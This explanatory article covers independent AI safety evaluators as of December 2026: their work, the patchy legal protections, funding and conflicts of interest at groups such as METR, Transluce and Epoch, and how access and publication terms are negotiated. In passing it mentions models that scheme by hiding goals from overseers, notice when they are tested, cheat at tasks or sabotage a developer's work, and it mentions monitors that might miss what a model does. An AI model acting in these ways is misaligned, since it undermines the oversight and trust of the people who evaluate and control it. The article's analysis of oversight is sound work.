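# How independent AI safety evaluators earn trust without legal authority

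## What third-party AI evaluators do and what the law gives them

A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models, or reviews its safety practices, and reports the results. Developers, the companies that build and release models, also test their own models. With each major release they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the tests and the safeguards. Most readers cannot check a system card themselves, and an outside evaluator offers them a second opinion from people who do not sell the model.

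Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has pushed for legislation on outside verification, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests for dangerous capabilities and reviews developers' safety arguments. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models scheme, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the evaluators' industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio tests models' abilities in biology, Palisade Research studies what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research works on the risk of humans losing control of them. The British government has its own testing body, the UK AI Security Institute, and consulting firms such as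 Accenture and Booz Allen have also entered the field.

Private evaluators work by invitation and under contract. As of December 2026, almost nothing in the law requires a developer to give them access or protects what they write afterwards.

### Four kinds of work

Evaluators are best known for testing models before release. They give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure capability, for instance in hacking or biology, and others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. A worrying result may lead the developer to add safeguards or postpone the release.

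A risk report is a developer's argument about how dangerous its models are. An evaluator who reviews one reads the argument and its supporting evidence, some of it confidential, and judges whether the conclusion follows. The evaluator may run no tests. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

Third-party evaluators can also investigate incidents after they happen. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since proposed a voluntary incident-reporting scheme under which outside auditors would take part in the more complex cases.

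In an embedded evaluation, the evaluator's staff work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and people. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with Accenture, in mid-September 2026. Accenture's evaluators are to have access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in the same setup.

These jobs require different kinds of trust. In *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, Buck, who works at Redwood Research, separates generating facts (running a test, attacking a safeguard) from analysing existing evidence. He doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills differ and most of the facts that matter will come from the developer anyway. He also asks whether a report's conclusion rests on facts the report leaves out, as when an evaluator sees private material and passes on only a verdict.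 He calls this "evidence-laundering", but doesn't mean it as an insult. In his classification, METR's review of the Anthropic report does this with the company's secrets, while capability tests by METR and the UK institute withhold the assessor's own. Outsiders can at least try a similar test on the released model, but they can't repeat a review of confidential documents, so trust in a review depends much more on the reviewer's reputation.

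Some outside work is hardly a check on the developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, lists "supplementation" as one function of third-party assessment. The developer brings in specialists, or extra staff during a busy period of testing, and the work focuses less on examining the developer's safety claims. This help is useful, but a system card's statement that an outside firm "took part in testing" may refer to nothing more.

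### How a financial auditor differs

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for companies to work with an "auditor or evaluator", as if they were the same. In this field, an auditor is an outside examiner who checks claims against a set standard and has defined duties and rights of access. The obvious model is the accountant who audits a company's books. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 sets out that accountant's duties and rights.

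Statutory auditors need a licence and must belong to a recognised professional body. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board also registers and inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Anyone, however, may set up as an AI evaluator. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that the wider business of checking AI systems was fragmented and largely ad hoc, and reported supporters' arguments for turning it into a profession.

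The financial auditor also has the right to access the company's books and accounts at any time and to demand explanations from its staff. Misleading the auditor is a crime. An AI developer decides what an evaluator can see and for how long. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

A financial auditor has a duty to state whether the accounts give a true and fair view, and to disclose any failure to obtain the information needed. AI evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for what their reports should include or leave out.

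An auditor's liability follows from its duties. An auditor who knowingly or recklessly signs a misleading report commits an offence, and the client can sue for negligence. An AI evaluator's clearest legal risk is publishing too much, which may breach a confidentiality agreement. If it publishes a bland report on a dangerous model, it mainly risks its reputation.

Most sizeable companies must obtain an audit, though they can change auditors. An AI developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can find another evaluator or do without one, which is why Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI developers "have all the bargaining power".

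Legal powers don't guarantee that an evaluator will report problems. Arthur Andersen had a licence and access to the books of the energy company Enron, but a reader commenting on Buck's post recalled that it stayed quiet because Enron was too big a client to lose.

### The law in December 2026

Six texts are relevant to outside evaluation of AI: the White House accord; the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives; statutes in California, New York and Illinois; and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

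| Text | In force? | What it asks of developers | What it gives evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor, a board committee | Nothing they can enforce |
| FRONTIER Act | No; a bill in committee | A yearly audit and, for the biggest, a licensed verifier | Would give licences, access and some immunity |
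| California, SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework; disclosure of how far outside evaluators took part | No right |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports | No right |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | A yearly independent audit | Clients who must hire an auditor |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for developers who sign | External evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Nothing they can enforce |

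President Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text says companies should have four layers of oversight, which are internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The external auditor therefore reports first to a committee of the developer's own directors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) notes that it has no legal weight. The accord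 does say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they might audit against. The pledges remain voluntary, and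 the timetable sets no deadline for completing the audits.

The FRONTIER Act is by far the most ambitious of the six, but it is not law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and it went to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November Trahan was reworking the text and might go ahead without Obernolte. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so a new version will probably have to start again.

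The July text still shows what statutory protection (rights that the law gives an examiner) might look like for an AI evaluator. It has two tiers. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A company above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework was good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

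The licensed verifier would have timely access, on request, to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would send a finished report to the government and the developer at the same time. It would have to describe any material limit on its access. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce. Knowing misrepresentation would be unlawful. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be unsafe, unless it had flagged the fault and the developer had failed to act.

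Even this bill leaves two gaps. The developer must publish the report but may first redact confidential material on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, though officials could ask for a review of redactions they thought too broad. The immunity from lawsuits covers only claims over losses from a catastrophe, so as worded it would not stop a developer from suing over a damaging report. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomed the bill but argued that oversight starts too late unless companies keep records as events happen.

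Illinois has gone further than any other state with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed in early July 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must retain an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, a duty "with no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the law, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the Illinois, California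 and New York laws are now similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. The federal FRONTIER Act as introduced would override all three on auditing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), whereas the version Trahan was drafting in November would displace only weaker state laws.

NPR's report that no law mandates third-party evaluation is thus right about laws now in effect, but it omits the requirement Illinois has enacted for 2028. A compliance audit is also narrower than most of what METR or Apollo do. An auditor may find that a company followed its framework exactly without determining whether the model is dangerous.

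In Europe, developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. NPR describes the arrangement as a recommendation, not a requirement. The closest thing to a legal right is in the Act itself, which lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. However, an evaluator whom a developer has turned away cannot invoke this power.

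### AVERI's four levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) gives the fullest account of what current assessments lack. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. These sources seldom reveal the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Developers who give evaluators non-public access do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

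They think publishing more would not be enough, because some of the details are properly secret and need an expert to interpret them. They propose frontier AI auditing, in which auditors with "deep, secure access to non-public information" would check a leading developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. It would examine the whole company rather than a single model, because a model that is never released to the public can still do harm inside the company. Each report should state the conditions under which its findings hold, because an accurate finding may become misleading within weeks, once the developer has changed the model or the software around it.

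Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how confident a reader can be in such an audit. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They place the best current practice at this level and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risk across the company. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor takes progressively less on trust, and at AAL-4 can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither of these two levels is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

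Even the best present-day reports are at the lowest level of the scale, where a developer determined to deceive its evaluator might succeed. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain if auditing grows, although authorship did not commit anyone to every claim. Buck objects on other grounds, naming the paper among those that conflate fact-finding with evidence analysis.

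### What a reader has to believe

A financial auditor's licence is evidence of competence. Rules on independence and the threat of prosecution give some reason to expect honesty, and the right of access means that the auditor could see what mattered. Readers of an AI evaluator's report need other evidence that the evaluator was competent, honest, and free to see and publish what mattered. The report is unreliable if the evaluator falls short on any one of these.

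Competence is hard to show in a field this young. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor intends. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that results may not mean much outside the specific settings of the test, and models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. Mallen still thinks the findings can mean a good deal, and cites strong evidence that when current AIs cheat at a task, they are not doing it for some long-term goal. Evaluators can help show their competence by publishing methods in enough detail for others to check, claiming no more than the evidence supports, and building a record that later events can confirm or contradict.

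What an evaluator can see and publish depends on its contract and on how it responds to pressure from the developer. SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days for testing the company's Astra model, but SecureBio got four, after it had already cut the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for independent evaluation, advises that at least 20 business days are often necessary. SecureBio disclosed the shortfall under that standard, so readers can judge how much weight to give the result.

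Buck describes a dilemma evaluators face when a developer shows them too little. If an evaluator lowers ratings for secrecy, it gives developers a reason to disclose more, but its ratings are no longer its best guess. When the website AI Lab Watch scored Google poorly on security for disclosing little, some people at Google DeepMind said they found the ratings less credible. If the evaluator gives its best guess instead, a developer with something to hide does better by hiding it.

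Critics press evaluators hardest on honesty. The relevant practices are disclosing money and personal ties, keeping people with a stake out of the work, and reporting a developer's objections without giving way to the bad ones. Accenture will see more of Anthropic than almost any other outsider, but it also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that some staff on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has also worked on nuclear safety, doubts that evaluators can be fully separate from the industry. He told NPR that people with the expertise to do the job will probably have come into contact with the industry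 during their careers.

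## Funding an evaluator and controlling conflicts of interest

An evaluator has to pay researchers who could work for an AI developer instead, and much of the money available for studying AI risk comes from the developers' employees and investors. Evaluators differ in which of this money they refuse and how much they disclose about the money they accept.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for leading models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 for outside organisations. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly on different developers' cards, and some took money from developers they helped to evaluate.

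The paper also tests whether a few funders dominate. Some overlap will happen by luck in any small field, so it compares the concentration of funding with what chance alone would produce, and finds that the real concentration is significantly higher. This is a weak test, because a foundation that worries about AI risk will naturally support several groups that study it. The result also doesn't show that money changed a finding. But two evaluators who agree may share a donor, so a reader should be slow to count them as two separate opinions.

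The map is incomplete because it includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, and only evaluations that developers chose to cite. The 68% is a simple count and does not measure how much any one evaluation influenced a release.

Donations to an evaluator can be highly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the larger gifts to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tests models and tracks the industry. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given it about $48 million since 2022, more than 95% of the total from donations listed with an amount.

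### Refusing developers' money

METR refuses more sources of funding than most evaluators. It takes no money from frontier AI companies, and says it cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, people who work at them. The rule used to be looser. In an undated fundraising appeal, METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding.

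Philanthropy has more than filled the gap. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), a group of donors housed at the conference organisation TED raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. A year later, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked for around $5 million for each main line of work in 2026. METR then secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Because donors often commit money over several years, METR's yearly budget may be less than the $142 million that some accounts get by doubling that figure.

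Other supporters on METR's list include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. METR also gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. The list doesn't include amounts, so readers can't tell how much METR relies on any one supporter.

An evaluator that refuses developers' money still has to match the salaries they pay. METR had only about 35 employees when it made this fundraising appeal, and Business Standard reports that it was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. METR explained in the appeal that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, so it needs people who might otherwise work for those developers. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has since said that the shortage is of talent, not money.

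If an evaluator refuses developers' fees, no developer can threaten to withhold one. METR says independent funding also lets it choose the most promising research. But it accepts free tokens, the units in which developers meter and sell the use of their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that tokens are the main product these companies sell and estimates that METR's supply is worth millions of dollars, but doesn't suggest that METR would resell them.

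The objection is partly right. Free tokens for testing a developer's own model are hardly a payment, since they only give the evaluator access to what it is examining. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for or cut back. Those tokens are a subsidy that the developer can end. METR calls the tokens "significant" but gives no dollar value. Publishing one would let readers judge how significant they are. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably pay for some of the tokens it uses for research.

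### Taking the money, or charging for the work

Transluce accepts donations from AI developers' employees and publishes the share of its revenue that they make up. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. The policy also lets Transluce charge developers for evaluations, though it had done no paid evaluations by early November 2026.

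These figures are unusually useful because they let a reader judge whether 32% is too much. The policy sets no ceiling, though. An unrestricted gift gives the donor no say over a report, but the donor still decides whether to give again. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares groups that live on Anthropic-derived wealth to a research institute funded by the drug company whose products it tests. The researchers may be honest and the drugs may work, but the institute becomes less able to say that a drug doesn't work. This effect is hard to detect in any particular report, because readers can't see criticism that was never written. That is a good reason to look at an evaluator's total income as well as who paid for a particular study.

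Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, expects much new philanthropy, some of it from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who leaves Anthropic, sells their shares and donates a month later would not count toward next year's percentage. METR's ban also refers to employees. Readers will learn less from both rules about an evaluator's ties to developer money as more people leave with their fortunes.

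Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, as their counterparts in older industries are, and says it generally asks for the market rate. It won't accept a fee that depends on the result, and it refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This keeps the relationship simple, since the developer buys a piece of work and owes nothing further. But the evaluator still wants to be hired again, and the developer still chooses who evaluates it.

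A large contractor such as Accenture or Booz Allen can staff a big job quickly and would survive losing one AI developer as a client. It also stands outside the small world of AI safety research, which matters because, Curi reports, some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing safety groups as too close to the top AI companies. But a contractor's other business can create a conflict of interest. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools, so disclosing its fee for an evaluation would reveal little about what it stands to lose. Arthur Andersen similarly earned millions from Enron in consulting fees on top of its audit work.

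### A fund that developers pay into

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers still pay for assessments but no longer choose the assessors. Each leading company would pay a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest a share of 0.05%, which at the time meant roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could provide the initial money.

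The plan would also require assessors to have a record of testing AI systems and good security of their own. An assessor who worked with only one company would have to rotate away from it after a set period. Assessors could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing showing that dependence on a client pushes findings in management's favour. Their fund directly addresses that dependence.

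The fund deals less well with two other problems. Evaluators would all depend on a single funder, so a group the fund disliked might have nowhere else to go. And without a law, the companies could stop paying. Developers as a group may also prefer lenient evaluators, which makes their industry body a poor fit to set up the fund. An evaluator with enough donors has little reason to join, and METR's recent commitments exceed the largest contribution Koivula and Tlaie had in mind. The fund would help smaller groups more, especially those that must now choose between taking a developer's fee and closing down.

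### What a conflict-of-interest policy should cover

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Transluce wrote its own policy to meet this requirement. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's rules run to about 19 pages, while the equivalent policy for medical journals takes about one, and that the rules ignore the large literature on conflicts of interest. His criticisms of particular clauses are more useful.

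Transluce's policy is to refuse funding that would give the donor editorial control or put a subject off limits. AEF-1 says the company whose system is under test must not control the evaluator, financially or organisationally. Bak-Coleman notes that this rule doesn't cover competitors. It would let OpenAI control an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held. His example is Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. He acknowledges that the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a rule that would fit such cases. It lets people with ties to the maker of a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

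Transluce partly closes this gap. When it publishes findings about a system, it discloses whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or the employees of either. Neither its policy nor AEF-1, according to Bak-Coleman, requires an evaluator to disclose its donors' investments in AI companies.

Transluce holds no shares in developers and no other asset tied directly to their value. Epoch AI, by contrast, puts part of its funds into semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that it will then have more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. That may be sensible for an institute that forecasts AI progress, but it is a poor fit for one that also publishes test scores for the same industry's products. For individuals, Transluce bars anyone with a "significant" financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, but does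 not say how much is significant. Apollo Research recuses anyone it considers to have any financial interest, which is an easier rule to apply.

The clause on jobs is the weakest part of AEF-1. Its checklist asks whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, and so can someone with a job offer from it. Bak-Coleman found real cases:

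- A METR assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded "No".
- A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor on that model's system card.
- A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI, and the report's checklist doesn't show his previous job.

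Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from disclosures METR published with the assessment, so the fault in that case is in AEF-1's question. Transluce's policy has a similar gap. It automatically recuses people who currently work for a developer, but relies on a general duty to report possible conflicts for past jobs and pending offers. An evaluator could adopt the rule used by the scientific journal PNAS, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Because the rule concerns disclosure, the evaluator could still hire former developer staff, whose knowledge it needs. It should also require staff to report job talks as soon as they begin.

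Conflict-of-interest rules about family usually cover only the household. AEF-1 asks about shares held directly by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant, and Transluce's recusal rule covers the same people. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical founder who gives his sister his shares in their company, leaves, sets up an evaluator, and then accepts a job from her while evaluating the company. In his reading, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this. Ties to friends and former housemates are even harder to define in a rule.

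In a policy quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), METR tells staff to write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test catches ties that a fixed list would miss, but METR applies it to its own people. Evaluators do best to combine fixed rules for predictable conflicts with the reasonable-outsider test for everything else.

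A funding policy needs a separate clause on gifts in kind, because an evaluator can truthfully say it takes no money while using a great deal of free computing. Transluce names such gifts in each piece of research that used them, so readers of that research can see them, but its policy doesn't require it to state their value.

If a developer pays Transluce for an evaluation, Transluce will disclose the payment and require the developer to disclose it too, even when the developer uses the result only for internal governance or to satisfy a regulator. The developer's disclosure matters because many people will first see an evaluation in a system card, where they may not learn who paid for it unless the developer says so.

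### FrontierMath and the cost of late disclosure

Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, with help from outside contributors. OpenAI commissioned the test and owns its content, according to TechRepublic. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's role late. Meeri, a commenter on the charity-funding site Manifund, objected that Epoch had worked for OpenAI "secretly" without telling the contributors, and saw this as a reason not to give Epoch more money. Meeri quoted Epoch's earlier description of its funding, which attributed roughly 75% to Open Philanthropy and the rest to donors and "service agreements with collaborators". That description may have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it that OpenAI was a collaborator.

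In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rivals scored about 2%. OpenAI owned the test, and people who had only just learned of the arrangement had reason to be suspicious. Epoch's own test, published in April 2025, put the released o3 at about 10%. The gap could have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI had used a pre-release version of the model and the set of problems had changed in between. Epoch published the much lower score even though OpenAI was its client, so the money evidently didn't stop it from reporting bad news. Epoch would have avoided much of the suspicion if it had told contributors and readers about the arrangement at the start.

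Epoch AI now promises to disclose any research sponsorship and any data-access agreement with industry. It lists its engagements by client, including FrontierMath and two further projects with OpenAI in 2026, and says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable when choosing partners. Naming clients is an improvement on "collaborators". However, Epoch gives amounts for donations but not for commercial work, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. The promise also sets no deadline for disclosure, even though Epoch's mistake over FrontierMath was disclosing too late.

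### METR's ties to Anthropic and effective altruism

A fierce argument about conflicts of interest began in September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for evaluators to work inside AI companies and named METR as an example. Gyges replied that METR was too small, too dependent on Anthropic's goodwill and too close to the company's staff to be a meaningful check. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* recounts how Kevin Bass, who writes a newsletter, accused METR of such conflicts in an X post that drew nearly five million views. In late November, Bak-Coleman extended the charge to the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. The critics mix money, personal relationships and shared beliefs, which need different remedies.

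Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, owned a stake in Anthropic. Bass says the stake's value helps to fund Coefficient Giving and a related foundation, and that both support METR. Protos did not check this claim. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not gone to Coefficient. Coefficient is not named on METR's public list of supporters, but the list ends with "many others".

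Gyges makes a more specific version of this claim, that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits there is no proof. If the grant is as Gyges describes, some money did reach METR from a funder whose main backers hold Anthropic shares, though the financial link is distant. For it to bias a report, METR's staff would have to soften a finding to protect the investments of a donor two steps away. The free tokens are a more direct benefit, and METR acknowledges them.

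The personal ties are closer and better documented. METR has disclosed that its staff have ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. This answers the charge that the two roles overlapped, but doesn't establish when talks about the board seat began. AEF-1 likewise doesn't cover when talks about job offers began. Critics also point to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. His ties connect a funder to a developer, so they are weaker evidence about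 the people who write METR's reports.

AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the developers are well placed to judge what models can do. Both points are fair and help explain why conflicts are common, but they don't make the conflicts harmless. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR could meet that standard for the few people who lead each assessment, even if it can't for its whole staff.

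Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many of its members think advanced AI could destroy humanity. Bak-Coleman traces how the movement's charities funded many of the evaluators and the same people move between charities, developers and evaluators. For instance, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. He asks how the public would react if donors and staff linked BP and Shell to an environmental watchdog in the same way.

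The comparison works for the money and the job moves but less well for the beliefs, because people who fear AI have a motive to report danger, whereas Anthropic's friends and investors have a motive to play it down. Shared beliefs are more likely to affect which risks evaluators study and whether they give the benefit of the doubt to a developer that shares their fears. Recusal can't prevent that, but readers can look for evaluators with other convictions and check whether the published evidence would persuade someone who doesn't share METR's worries.

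According to Bak-Coleman, people involved in the Forum responded to his first article by pointing him to AEF-1, which he then criticized in detail. Gyges proposed a better answer, in which METR would hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. This would cost little compared with $71 million, and someone other than METR would judge what a reasonable outsider would think.

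## Negotiating access and the right to publish

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's permission to start work. They agree on terms before the evaluator has seen much of the company from inside, so the evaluator often has to guess what a clause will hide, which the developer already knows. Readers of the report seldom see the contract, so they rely on the evaluator to tell them what it could examine and who had final approval of the text. The evaluator can tell them only if the contract allows it.

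### Terms to settle before the work starts

The scope of access matters most, because it limits what a reassuring result can mean. Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that the developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and the danger depends partly on whether the company's monitors cover everything the model does and how staff respond to warning signs. Tests of a finished model reveal little about either. Apollo concludes that outside testers need access equivalent to an employee's. It had an interest in this conclusion, because it was preparing to offer this kind of work. Its point about timing is still sound, since the problems behind the Hugging Face incident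 arose well before any final checkpoint existed.

The contract also has to say which records, systems and people the evaluator can consult. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Existing documents are the hardest for a developer to tailor to the review, because they were written before the evaluator asked for them. Written answers can be accurate but omit unfavorable details. An interviewer can follow up on a vague reply, but employees may hold back if a manager is listening or the company chose them for the interview.

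Time is easier to specify. Recent engagements have ranged from four business days, for SecureBio's work on OpenAI's Astra, to four months, for Apollo's work at OpenAI. A contract should also specify when evaluators will receive the material, since the investigators of the Hugging Face incident got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit.

Developers want a say over who evaluates them. In many of the agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026, the company can approve each member of the evaluator's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Any company would vet outsiders before showing them its source code, but an unlimited right of refusal could also keep out a well-informed critic. An evaluator could reasonably ask that refusals be based on stated grounds, such as security, or that it be allowed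 to report them.

An evaluator's freedom to publish can depend on how its contract defines "confidential." Reuters saw a contract of a type already in use, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the definition covers everything the evaluator learns inside the company, the developer can block any useful report. The developer has much less room to do this if both sides agree in advance on a short list of confidential categories.

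Finally, the two sides must agree on whether the developer approves the draft or only comments on it, how many days it has to do so, and whether the evaluator may tell readers about a redaction and argue against it. Secret redactions damage trust the most, because readers can't tell whether a report is complete.

### What evaluators have asked for

Small organisations that each negotiate alone with a rich company tend to accept whatever terms the previous organisation accepted. Evaluators have tried to set common minimum terms.

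AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions on access, resources and autonomy. Under resources it gives advice on testing time, and under autonomy it bans control by the company being tested. Readers benefit when an evaluator discloses a shortfall under the standard, as SecureBio did. The standard is less useful to evaluators in negotiations, because a developer that doesn't mind the disclosure can still refuse more testing time.

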